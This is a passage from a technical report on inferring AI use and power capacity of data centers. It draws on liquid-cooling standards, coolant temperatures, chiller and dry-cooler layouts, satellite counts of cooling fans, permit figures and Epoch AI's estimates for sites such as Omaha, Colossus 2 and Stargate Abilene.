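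The value of a liquid-cooling order is a poor guide to the number of racks. A Chinese broker puts the liquid-cooling parts at about $41,500 for a GB200 rack and $55,700 for the next generation, according to 第一财经's *中信建投：当前行业处于三重共振放量期 继续看好液冷板块配置价值* (2026). 金融界's *我国首部数据中心液冷国标发布，2026年成为液冷放量元年* (2026) gives $140,000 to $160,000 for a Rubin rack. The two estimates may count different parts. A $10 million order could mean about 180 racks or roughly 60 to 70, depending on which estimate the analyst used.

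Floor loads can only support other evidence of liquid cooling. A GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and an owner who plans for hundreds of them may specify a stronger floor. But racks full of disk drives can also weigh more than a tonne, and many data centers stand on concrete slabs that can hold either kind of rack.

### What the new standards cover

China published its first national standard for liquid-cooled data centers, GB/T 48023-2026, in August 2026. It takes effect on February 1, 2027. A subsidiary of the supercomputer maker Sugon led the drafting, according to 金融界. The standard covers cold-plate systems but not immersion cooling.

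投资者网's *国内冷板式液冷国家标准正式发布，高密度AI智算散热迎来统一规范，液冷产业从试点走向规模化普及* (2026) describes China's national standard for cold-plate liquid cooling. The standard includes a grading of systems, methods for calculating flow, minimum performance for the main components, and tests of complete equipment. It also has rules on leak detection, corrosion, choice of coolant, installation and operation. Until now, suppliers have made cold plates, couplings and CDUs to different specifications, and most projects have needed custom designs. Two more national standards, one for liquid-cooled racks and one for components, take effect on March 1 and April 1, 2027, according to 中金在线.

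An inspector can use the standard as a list of documents to request. A site built to it should have flow calculations, component test reports, a coolant specification and a plan for detecting leaks. The "T" in the standard's number means it is voluntary, so the absence of these documents is only weak evidence against liquid cooling. A tender that cites the standard is good evidence of cold plates but doesn't show which chips the site uses, because the standard applies to data centers in general.

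Test records may be harder to dismiss than design documents, since suppliers produce them for hardware that exists. *《数据中心液冷系统用管路及组件 冷板式》编制说明* (2026), a draft from the Chinese industry group 中国电子装备技术开发协会, would have suppliers check cold-plate assemblies for leaks with helium and put them through at least 500,000 pressure pulses. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore launches world’s first liquid cooling standard for data centres* (2026) announces a standard for tropical climates that also covers floor loading, pipe materials and ways of connecting CDUs to existing air-cooled halls, all of which should appear in the plans for a conversion to liquid cooling.

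### What an inspector would see

In a hall with room air cooling, an inspector would find servers with open front grilles and running fans, and a strong flow of warm air behind the racks. Parker puts the noise in such halls at 85 decibels or more, loud enough to require ear protection. Liquid-cooled rear doors would add thick radiator panels and water hoses, but the servers would have no liquid connections.

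A hall of GB200 or GB300 racks would show signs of both liquid and air cooling. Manifolds and pairs of hoses run up the back of each rack, and the coolant distribution units (CDUs) stand at the ends of rows or in a room next door. The hall would still have fans, air handlers and probably barriers between warm and cold air. An inspector who looked only at the front of the racks could easily think the hall was only air cooled.

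Rubin racks have no fans, so there would be no strong draught behind them. The room could also be warm, because the racks don't need cool air. Storage and management racks in the same hall may still have fans, so fan noise from one corner would not contradict the other evidence of liquid cooling.

Hoses between neighbouring cabinets are a sign of sidecars. Every accelerator rack stands beside a cabinet that contains no servers and blows out hot air, and no other pipes lead away from either.

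Immersion tanks look like large chests, with hoists nearby for lifting out servers. They don't have to be in a data hall; *Guizhou unveils first liquid-cooled computing cabin* (2026) describes a 40-foot shipping container with four immersion cabinets and an external closed loop. Rahkonen found that cryptocurrency miners used immersion in dense installations but that it was not yet widely used for AI, so tanks are weaker evidence of AI than cold plates.

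An inspector can also measure how much of the heat the liquid carries, because CDUs monitor their own flow and temperatures. Suppose a CDU serves 14 racks whose power meters show a total draw of 1,680 kW. If it pumps 30 litres of water a second and the water returns 10 K warmer, the liquid is carrying 30 × 4.18 × 10 = 1,254 kW, or 75% of the heat. The glycol in PG25 lowers the result by a few percent. This check shows that the cooling system is in use, which the presence of pipes and hoses alone does not. If the inspector may also open a server, the chips under the cold plates will show what the hall is used for.

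### How common liquid cooling is

In Uptime Institute's *2024 Cooling Systems Survey* (2024), 22% of 453 owners and operators said they used some direct liquid cooling, which includes cold plates and immersion. Another 61% said they would consider it. Water-cooled cold plates were the most common type.

Most users of liquid cooling had it in only some of their racks or servers. Of the 94 who gave a figure, 48% had it on fewer than 10% of their racks. In a separate question, 30% of users said it was limited to a few servers, 47% had it in some racks and 17% made substantial use of it. Only 5% had at least one data center that relied mainly on liquid cooling. That is about five respondents, or roughly 1% of all the owners and operators who answered the first question.

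The following year, Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025) again found 22% using direct liquid cooling, this time among 512 respondents, while 75% used room air. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) reports 18% of 388 respondents for a differently worded question in the same survey. Chance alone could explain a four-point gap with samples of this size. Uptime Institute's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* (2026) had 1,034 respondents, but only subscribers can see the percentages.

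Like Uptime's survey of rack density, these surveys reach few of the companies that build the largest AI data centers. Cloud and hosting companies made up 4% of all respondents in 2024 and 3% in 2025. Only 2% to 3% of respondents were in China. 中金在线 estimates that 20% of servers there had liquid cooling in 2025, up from less than 3% in 2021, while 金融界 puts the 2025 share at 12%.

About a fifth of operators have some liquid cooling, so a few CDUs or an order for cold plates is weak evidence that a particular hall is used for AI. Halls where liquid carries most of the heat are much rarer outside AI. Uptime Institute's *Water cold plates lead in the small, but growing, world of DLC* (2024) found the largest installations in AI development, cryptocurrency, engineering and academic research, so an analyst who finds a large installation has only a few alternatives to AI to rule out.

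## What chillers and dry coolers reveal about coolant temperature

The type of outdoor equipment a hall needs depends on how warm the building's water can be. A dry cooler can, at best, cool water returning from the hall to the temperature of the outdoor air. A chiller can cool it further, but its compressor uses a lot of power.

Ordinary servers need cool air, which takes cool water to produce. Racks of recent accelerators can be cooled with water at more than 40 °C, so their owners may be able to leave out the chillers. A site with dry coolers and no chillers may therefore have liquid-cooled racks, depending on how hot its summers get.

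### Sizing the plant for a 35 °C day

Suppose a hall's air handlers receive water at 15 °C and return it at 25 °C. When it is 35 °C outside, a dry cooler would heat this water, so the hall needs refrigeration. Many older halls use even colder water. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional design with water supplied at 7 °C and returned at 13 °C, temperatures that data centers inherited from office air conditioning.

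A chiller's power use rises with its lift, the gap between the temperatures at which it absorbs and releases heat. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a large air-cooled chiller that cools water from 30 °C to 20 °C. On a 35 °C day, it can remove 2 MW of heat using 500 kW. At that ratio, the chillers for a 24 MW hall would draw 6 MW.

Warmer water reduces the lift. Parker cites an industry estimate that each extra degree cuts the energy used for cooling by about 4%. Trane, which makes chillers, presents a design in *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory* that supplies 93% of the cooling load with water at 26 °C instead of 22 °C. Trane calculates that this improves the cooling system's efficiency by 14%, close to the figure of about 15% that the industry estimate would predict.

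Suppose the racks accept coolant at 45 °C. The CDU can transfer heat from the coolant to the building's water only if the water is cooler. The CDU in Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory*, a sister design that includes dry coolers, needs a difference of 4 K, so the building's water must arrive at 41 °C or below. When the outdoor air is 35 °C, the dry cooler must therefore cool the water to within 6 K of the air temperature.

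The size of the dry cooler follows from this equation:

heat removed = heat transfer coefficient × coil area × temperature difference

The coil is the set of finned tubes that carries the water past the fans. The coefficient is the heat that crosses each square metre of the coil for each kelvin of difference between the water and the air. Suppose the water returns from the hall at 51 °C and leaves the dry cooler at 41 °C. If the air flows in the opposite direction and warms by the same 10 K, from 35 °C to 45 °C, the water is 6 K warmer than the air all along the coil.

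At a site that never gets hotter than 25 °C, the difference would be 16 K, and the same heat would need 6 ÷ 16 = 38% of the coil area needed at the 35 °C site. At a site that reaches 40 °C, the difference would be 1 K, and the coil would need six times the area of the one at the 35 °C site. Designers can reduce that area by adding fans, since more air warms up less as it crosses the coil. Even with unlimited airflow, the 40 °C site would need 2.4 times the coil area of the 35 °C site.

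| Hottest outdoor air | Difference from 41 °C water | Coil area, air warming by 10 K | Coil area, unlimited airflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 16 K | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 35 °C | 6 K | 1 | 1 |
| 40 °C | 1 K | 6 | 2.4 |
| 41 °C or more | None | Impossible | Impossible |

Each column compares coil areas with the area needed at 35 °C. Real dry coolers fall between the two columns. The air that reaches them can also be hotter than recorded local temperatures, because coolers in large groups may draw in each other's hot exhaust air.

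Adiabatic cooling can make a dry cooler usable in a hot, dry place. The operator wets pads in front of the coil or sprays mist into the incoming air, which cools as the water evaporates. If this lowered the air from 40 °C to 30 °C, the temperature difference between the air and 41 °C coolant water would grow from 1 K to 11 K. Adiabatic cooling works less well in humid air.

### Nvidia's 45 °C design

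In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Vera Rubin systems could use water at 45 °C and that "no water chillers are necessary for data centers", as Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports. The next day, shares in the cooling companies Johnson Controls and Trane fell 7.5% and 5.3%, according to Reuters' *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026).

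In Nvidia's June account, Parker wrote that coolant can enter a Rubin rack at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. Ali Heydari, who directs Nvidia's data center cooling work, said that designs with dry coolers might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. Parker contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, Arizona. Phoenix often gets hotter than 41 °C in summer, so dry coolers alone couldn't deliver water at 41 °C there.

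These are the maker's own statements about what its equipment allows, and a Rubin site may still have chillers. An owner who needs chillers for only 1% of the year, about 88 hours, still has to buy and install them, so they will appear in the plans.

The campus design in Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, based on a guide from August 2026, has chillers inside two utility buildings and dry coolers outside that release the chillers' heat. A satellite image of such a campus would show the dry coolers but not the chillers.

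Huang said that Grace Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, used equally warm water. *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?* (Haddon, 2026) reports that the head of one liquid-cooling company put Blackwell's limit at 40 °C, while an executive at another said the company had equipped GB200 sites designed for 44 °C. Dry coolers sized for warm water could therefore serve either generation.

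Sources also differ on where the 45 °C limit applies. Parker gives it for coolant entering the rack, but ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles* gives it for the building's water. If ASHRAE is right, the building's water can be 10 K warmer than the outside air on a 35 °C day, instead of 6 K, and a dry cooler needs 40% less coil. An analyst who finds "45 °C" on a drawing should check which loop it describes.

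### ASHRAE's water temperature classes

Plans and equipment specifications often give a water temperature as an ASHRAE class. Each class covers building supply water from 2 °C up to a maximum, which has been part of the class name since 2021, as in W40. Older documents use the names W1 to W5. The typical equipment listed below comes from ASHRAE (2015), which predates W40.

| Class | Old name | Warmest supply water | Main equipment | Supplementary equipment |
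|---|---|---|---|---|
| W17 | W1 | 17 °C | Chiller/cooling tower | Dry cooler or cooling tower for cool weather |
| W27 | W2 | 27 °C | Chiller/cooling tower | Dry cooler or cooling tower for cool weather |
| W32 | W3 | 32 °C | Cooling tower | Chiller |
| W40 | None | 40 °C | Not listed | Not listed |
| W45 | W4 | 45 °C | Dry cooler or cooling tower | None |
| W+ | W5 | Above 45 °C | Building heating system | Cooling tower |

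Equipment now has to deliver full performance over the whole temperature range of its class. Before 2021, some manufacturers used the W4 label for equipment whose upper limit was somewhere between 32 °C and 45 °C, according to Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2024). An old W4 label is therefore weaker evidence than a new W45 label that equipment can run at full performance with 45 °C coolant.

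A class describes the water temperature the equipment can accept, which may be much warmer than what the site supplies. A W45 rack, for example, must also work with water at 20 °C. A CDU between the rack and the building water lowers the maximum building water temperature. If the rack accepts coolant at up to 45 °C and the CDU needs a 4 K difference, the building water can be at most 41 °C, so the combination meets W40 but not W45.

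It is unclear how long warm water will be able to cool new chips. In its 2021 white paper, ASHRAE expected more powerful chips to need cooler water, with products moving from W45 to W32 and eventually to W27. Nvidia's racks have since become far more powerful without needing cooler water. According to ASHRAE's newer guidance, the industry still disagrees, and some regard warm water as a temporary solution because they doubt it can keep up with rising power. Its future also depends on how often chips fail when they run hot.

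### Testing the marker against the climate

Dry coolers without chillers are strong evidence of warm-liquid racks only where ordinary servers couldn't manage with the same equipment. To check this, an analyst can estimate how hot the air reaching ordinary servers would get:

server air temperature = outdoor temperature + dry cooler difference + air handler difference

Both Trane designs use water at 22 °C to supply air at 27 °C, so the air is 5 K warmer than the water. If the dry cooler supplies water 6 K warmer than the outdoor air, the servers would get air at 46 °C on a 35 °C day. ASHRAE recommends 18 °C to 27 °C, and the limit for its most tolerant class of server is 45 °C. A larger dry cooler that reduced the 6 K difference to 3 K would only lower the air to 43 °C. A site that must run on 35 °C days with dry coolers alone, and without evaporating water, almost certainly has racks that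 accept warm liquid.

At a site that never gets hotter than 16 °C, the servers would receive air at 27 °C, within the recommended range. If it were 25 °C outdoors, they would receive air at 36 °C, which is too hot for many operators. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies typically run their own servers with air above 30 °C, and sometimes above 40 °C.

As a rough guide, the marker is strong where the hottest days exceed 30 °C and weak where they stay below 25 °C. Between those temperatures, its strength depends on how much heat the owner's servers can tolerate. The analyst should use the highest outdoor temperature the plant is designed for, because an annual average doesn't show how hot the hottest day gets.

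Examples from cold countries support this caution. Tate Cantrell, the chief technology officer of the data center company Verne, told Haddon that the company has long cooled sites in the Nordic countries, including air-cooled ones, without chillers. However, Motivair's *AI factory cooling vs cloud data centers* (2026) describes a site in Norway that needs no refrigeration on 330 days a year but relies on chillers for the other 35.

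Evaporation is the main source of false positives in warm places. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe Microsoft halls in Iowa, where summers are hot, that cool ordinary servers with outdoor dry coolers and no refrigeration. These halls evaporate water to cool the air. Before applying the climate test, an analyst should therefore look for a large water connection, water treatment equipment or adiabatic pads in the purchase records.

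Even if analysts correctly infer that warm liquid cools a hall's racks, the hall may not be for AI. According to ASHRAE's white paper, the SuperMUC-NG supercomputer near Munich cools ordinary Intel processors with water at 40 °C to 45 °C.

### Why AI halls still have chillers

Chillers are poor evidence that a data center isn't used for AI. Trane's two designs for Albuquerque both supply coolant at 30 °C to blocks of 512 racks, with each rack drawing 200 kW. Both allow for outdoor temperatures of up to 40 °C. One design has dry coolers outside and large chillers indoors. The other has only air-cooled chillers, about 35 per block for the liquid-cooled load, not counting spares. An analyst who treated chillers as a sign of ordinary servers would misclassify the second design.

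AI halls keep chillers partly because they also contain air-cooled equipment. Motivair, a cooling supplier owned by Schneider Electric, describes a Vera Rubin hall with up to 64 accelerator racks at 227 kW each. The hall also has 34 air-cooled network racks, 24 at 20 kW each and 10 at 40 kW each. Chillers supply the air handlers with water at 20 °C. Although Parker describes the Rubin rack as fully liquid cooled, Motivair assigns 4% of the rack's heat to air. With every rack at full power, air would remove about 1.5 MW of the hall's 15.4 MW of heat, or 9%.

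Older accelerators are another reason. Racks of H100 and B300 servers use air cooling, so they need chillers wherever ordinary servers do. At xAI's Memphis site, which has H100 and H200 GPUs, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found air-cooled chillers and cooling towers that probably serve more chillers indoors.

Many operators also choose cooler water than their racks need. Motivair says they do so to protect reliability and meet contract terms. Eric Williams of the data center developer Compass told Haddon that its largest customers consistently run some workloads at lower temperatures. Compass now designs its buildings for 80% liquid and 20% air cooling, and can change the mix later. A developer that doesn't know which chips a tenant will bring has good reason to install chillers, because other companies' chips may need cooler water than Nvidia's.

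Cooling suppliers have an interest in defending chillers, just as Nvidia has an interest in presenting its racks as easy to cool. But Compass buys cooling equipment, and Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) takes a similar view. Leaving chillers out could also save money. An executive at the liquid-cooling company DCX told Haddon that accepting water at 45 °C instead of 35 °C could cut spending on outdoor cooling by a third in a moderate climate such as northern Virginia's.

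### What the ratio of dry coolers to chillers can show

If dry coolers and chillers serve separate water loops, their capacities give an estimate of how much heat leaves in warm water:

warm-water share = dry cooler capacity ÷ (dry cooler capacity + chiller capacity)

Suppose a 24 MW hall at a site with hot summers has 21.6 MW of dry coolers and 2.4 MW of chillers, excluding spares. The dry coolers, which supply warm water, make up 90% of the cooling capacity, close to the liquid-cooled share in Motivair's Rubin hall. Ordinary servers couldn't use the dry coolers in summer, so the hall must be mainly liquid cooled.

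The formula fails if the same heat passes through both types of equipment. In Trane's design with dry coolers, water returns from the liquid-cooled racks at 36 °C, and the chillers move its heat into a separate loop that reaches the dry coolers at 53 °C. That is hot enough to release heat into the outside air on a 40 °C day. In cool weather the water can bypass the chillers. Ordinary servers could use the same arrangement, so you can't tell from the dry coolers what the racks need.

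Total capacity helps distinguish the two arrangements. If the dry coolers and chillers together roughly match the hall's heat, they probably serve separate loads. If each could handle nearly all of it alone, the chillers are either a backup for hot days or a stage between the hall and the dry coolers. The ratio is then weak evidence about the racks, and the analyst needs the piping diagram. Images aren't enough, because the chillers may be indoors.

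Design water temperatures, if the documents give them, are better evidence than the ratio. Supply water above about 35 °C strongly suggests liquid-cooled racks, because air handlers using it would deliver air at 40 °C or more. Cooler water could serve either racks or air handlers. Trane's chiller-only design supplies water at 26 °C to liquid-cooled racks and 22 °C to air handlers, a difference too small to classify a hall from one temperature. Two separate loops show that the designer planned for both kinds of cooling, and the heat load listed for each gives the split. A single loop doesn't rule out liquid cooling, because some plants chill all the water to the temperature the air handlers need, then warm part of it for the racks by mixing in warmer water.

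An inspector can read the supply temperature from gauges on the pipes, preferably on a hot afternoon. A reading of 40 °C would be strong evidence that the racks are cooled with warm liquid. A reading of 20 °C in winter would prove little, because dry coolers can supply cool water in cold weather even if the racks could tolerate warmer water.

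## Estimating cooling capacity from images and permits

The type of outdoor cooling equipment is a clue to how warm the coolant is, and the equipment's size shows how much heat it can remove. An analyst can therefore estimate IT power by counting the cooling units in an image, as Epoch AI does for its database. Epoch AI has published its formulas and some of its mistakes. The analyst also needs the size of the building to learn anything about AI from the power estimate.

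### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first has to find the cooling units, which usually stand in rows beside the building or on its roof. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, at 10 meters per pixel, show cleared land and new buildings but not machinery. The Federation of American Scientists says 50 cm per pixel is enough to recognize a data center's main features. Epoch AI recommends 30 cm or better for counting the fans on each unit. Visible fans also distinguish cooling units from backup generators, which stand in rows too. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

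The next step is to identify the type of equipment. Cooling towers are large rectangular blocks with a few big fans in a row. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top. Those at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, have 24 fans each. Dry equipment can also have large fans, so fan size alone doesn't prove a unit is a cooling tower. Vapor is better evidence, because only equipment that evaporates water produces it. Drone and thermal images can also help.

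The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans if the image is sharp enough. At 30 cm per pixel, a fan 5.5 metres across spans about 18 pixels. A one-pixel error changes the measured diameter by 5% and the calculated area by 11%. A chiller fan less than a metre across spans only about three pixels, so counting these fans is safer than measuring them.

Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, all of which are visible from above. It compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It uses one statistical model for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. Fan size matters because it limits how much air a unit can move. But an image doesn't show how fast the fans turn, and the heat a unit can remove also depends on the temperatures of the water and air.

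Two formulas convert cooling capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment. It is normally between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value.

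Suppose a site has 60 chillers of 2 MW each, including two spares. The formulas have no term for spares, so the analyst should subtract them first, which leaves 116 MW of cooling capacity. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.15 gives an IT power of 101 MW. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 shows that the whole facility could draw 141 MW.

Permits and plans may also list indoor chillers that pass their heat to cooling towers outside, so adding the chillers' capacity to the towers' would count the same heat twice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that a single indoor chiller can have a capacity of 15 to 20 MW.

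### Google's towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its method with a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. According to the caption, the model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The conversion from flow to heat uses a unit called the cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts and corresponds to 3 gallons a minute:

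144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 212 MW

However, that flow is for two buildings. The permit document, the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), concerns Westwood Solutions, which represents Google, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*. The fact sheet lists 14 towers, seven for each building. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute, so one building's towers handle 72,240 gallons a minute, which converts to 106 MW.

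Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database record for the site, lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. That is plausible with 106 MW of cooling but not with 210.5 MW. Most likely, the model's total covers both buildings and the caption gives the wrong number of towers. In that case, the model and permit figures agree to within 1%. If the model's figure of 210.5 MW was for seven towers, it was too high by a factor of two.

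Even 106 MW of cooling capacity is a little high for 79 MW of IT power. The ratio is 1.34, while Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google. One spare tower in each building would explain the difference, since the other six could remove 91 MW of heat, or 1.15 times the IT power.

The permit also gives the flow of water but not the heat it carries. Converting at 3 gallons a minute per ton assumes that the water cools by 5.6 K in the tower. The two buildings' combined flow of about 9,100 litres a second would carry 212 MW under that assumption, but 305 MW if the water cooled by 8 K. The close match in Omaha therefore supports the model only if the 5.6 K assumption holds there. Analysts can also confuse the cooling tower ton with the refrigeration ton, which is smaller, at 3,517 watts. That mistake would have given 169 MW instead of 212 MW.

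### What else a permit can reveal

Cooling towers appear in air permits because some of their water escapes as fine droplets, which leave mineral particles in the air when they dry. Regulators can estimate the yearly emissions as follows:

particle emissions = water flow × share lost as droplets × share of dissolved solids

In Omaha, the limits are 0.0005% for droplet loss and 3,200 parts per million for dissolved solids. At full flow all year, the formula gives 4.6 tonnes (5.07 US tons) of particle emissions, which matches the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's figure for the towers. If a permit omits the water flow but includes the particle emissions and the two limits, an analyst can divide the emissions by the limits to get the flow, then use the flow to estimate cooling capacity. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers release no droplets, so an air permit may not list them.

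Construction permits are better for forecasting, while operating permits are better for estimating what already exists. The earlier construction permit in Omaha allowed 176 large emergency generators, but the operating permit covers only equipment already on site, including the 81 generators Google had installed.

In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to allow 24 more two-cell towers at the site (*Westwood Solutions LLC*). If each new cell handled as much water as the existing ones, the new towers could remove 363 MW, enough for more than three buildings like the first two. Epoch AI expects only two more buildings after the third, at 79 MW each. The public notice doesn't give the flow per cell, so the new towers may be smaller or include more spares.

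An analyst shouldn't estimate a site's cooling capacity by multiplying the number of towers by a standard figure, because capacity per tower can vary. According to Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids*, permits suggest that Google's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will have more than twice as many towers per building as its Omaha site, although the power per building seems to be about the same.

### How large the errors are

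Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW means a range of 71 to 140 MW.

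The range of 77% to 118% probably makes the model look better than it would on a new site. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it calculates IT power as:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 allows for equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and networking. Epoch AI considers this calculation more reliable than counting fans, but rarely has the information to do it.

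Cooling estimates for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, can be compared with company figures at two dates. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there in August 2025 and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 chillers in September and also gives 200 MW. A company filing lists about 210 MW of "compute power" for the site's first group of chips. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone, so it multiplies by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. The chiller estimate was 84% of that. By June 2026 the site had grown, and the estimate from its cooling equipment was about 850 MW, or 90% of the 946 MW that Epoch AI derived from the filing.

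The uncertainty is sometimes larger. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave about 200 to 500 MW for the first Colossus site, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The published capacity was 300 MW.

Using several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building, from sources that included company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, or from 5% below to 29% above the 147 MW that Epoch AI chose as the most trustworthy.

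A later statement from Oracle supports the choice. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle said in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW in total, were ready for its customer. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, or 144 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. But the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported 103 MW per building, so the match shows that the two companies' figures are consistent and is weaker evidence of how well the fan count worked.

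Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it used its model for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers, which release heat without evaporating water.

Each cell of the Omaha cooling towers has a 5.5-metre fan and removes about 7.6 MW of heat. Without evaporation, the fan would have to blow air through its opening at about 80 km/h to remove that much heat by warming the air by 12 K. A cooling tower needs far less air because evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2,400 kJ, as much heat as 167 cubic metres of air absorb when they warm by 12 K.

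Epoch AI recognized that the Fairwater figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake could go unnoticed if it produced a more believable number. When the type of equipment is uncertain, the analyst should calculate capacity for each plausible type and report the whole range.

### Why megawatts don't identify AI

An analyst can't confirm from the cooling towers that the power goes to accelerators. The Omaha permit describes a data center that stores, processes and serves electronic data, and doesn't mention AI. Epoch AI estimates which chips are there from the date each building opened and its own data on which chips Google owned at the time.

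Epoch AI at first counted too many buildings at Prometheus, a Meta data center in Ohio, because the images didn't show that some of them weren't for AI. In April 2026 it removed five ordinary data center buildings and a tent-like structure from its estimate, which cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* credits the correction to an industry expert who knew the project.

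Cooling equipment can also be in place months before the chips are running. Two more buildings at Stargate Abilene looked complete from outside in March 2026. In April, Oracle said only 200 MW was operational there, which matched the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI moved its date for the next two from April to late May.

Once other evidence has established that a site is for AI, its cooling equipment can help narrow down the type of chip. Some of the Abilene buildings have the same design as the others but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI took this as a sign that they hold the same number of servers but that each server uses more power, which fits Nvidia's B300 replacing the B200. Epoch AI could make this inference because it already knew that the buildings held Nvidia GPUs.

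### Cooling capacity per square metre

Dense racks need less floor space for the same power, so cooling capacity divided by floor area is a better marker of AI than cooling capacity alone:

cooling density = cooling capacity without spares ÷ (building footprint × number of storeys)

*Confidential Data Center Campus (Wisconsin)*, by the builder Weitz, describes a single-storey, 202 MW AI data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that covers 500,000 square feet (about 46,500 square metres). It has a 10 MW area and several 32 MW modules, each with 16 MW of IT load on either side. Six modules and the 10 MW area add up to 202 MW, so the total appears to be IT power. The cooling system must remove at least 202 MW of heat, or about 4.3 kW per square metre of building.

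For comparison, Comfort Systems USA's *Job Fact Sheet* describes a small conventional data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with 2 MW of power and 18,000 square feet (1,670 square metres) of data hall. The electrical equipment is on the ground floor, the hall is above it, and the cooling equipment is on the roof. If the two floors are the same size, the building has 0.6 kW per square metre of floor, about a seventh of the figure for Port Washington.

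An analyst working only from an image could easily overestimate Papillion's power per square metre. The building has 32 indoor air conditioners, each connected to its own outdoor unit. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, air conditioners of this type can remove up to 100 kW each. Together they could remove up to 3.2 MW, but the computers need only 2 MW. Dividing 3.2 MW by the area of the roof would give 1.9 kW per square metre, more than three times the correct figure, because it includes spare capacity (a factor of 1.6) and leaves out the extra floor (a factor of 2).

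Plans are the best source for the number of storeys. Without them, an analyst can estimate a building's height by multiplying the length of its shadow by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A tall building may still have only one storey, because some designs put pipes and air ducts above the racks.

The same calculation for other sites shows how much AI data centers vary. Baxtel's directory page *Google Omaha, NE* lists about 1.43 million square feet across roughly four buildings, or 33,300 square metres each. Counting one of the seven towers as a spare, that is 2.7 kW per square metre. Colossus 2 began in a warehouse of a million square feet, according to SemiAnalysis. Its first 200 MW of cooling came to 2.2 kW per square metre. By April 2026 the site had 490 MW of IT power, and work on the second building's cooling array was only beginning. If all of that power was in the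 first building, its density had reached 5.3 kW per square metre.

| Building | Power or cooling | Floor area | kW per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion, conventional | 2 MW | 3,300 m² | 0.6 |
| Ajman, advertised for AI | 100 MW | 100,000 m² | 1.0 |
| Colossus 2, September 2025 | 200 MW | 93,000 m² | 2.2 |
| Omaha, one building | 91 MW | 33,300 m² | 2.7 |
| Port Washington, AI | 202 MW | 46,500 m² | 4.3 |
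| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 490 MW | 93,000 m² | 5.3 |

Khazna advertised its Ajman data center as built for AI, but the announced figures give only 1.0 kW per square metre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ajman would therefore be a false negative if it does fill up with accelerators. The 100,000 square metres used in the calculation may include land around the building, which would make the true density higher. A building can also look much less dense while its owner is still adding equipment, as Colossus 2 did.

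Comparing Papillion with Port Washington makes the marker look stronger than it is, because Papillion has about a hundredth of the power and Weitz advertises Port Washington as having more power per square foot than any other data center on the market. The two imaginary 24 MW buildings from the floor area discussion are a fairer comparison, because they differ only in their racks. The one with ordinary 10 kW racks had 1.9 kW per square metre, and the one with 133 kW racks had 3.7. If the estimates were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the first could appear to have 2.7 kW per square metre and the second 2.6. An analyst counting fans could therefore confuse the two even if they knew the exact floor area.

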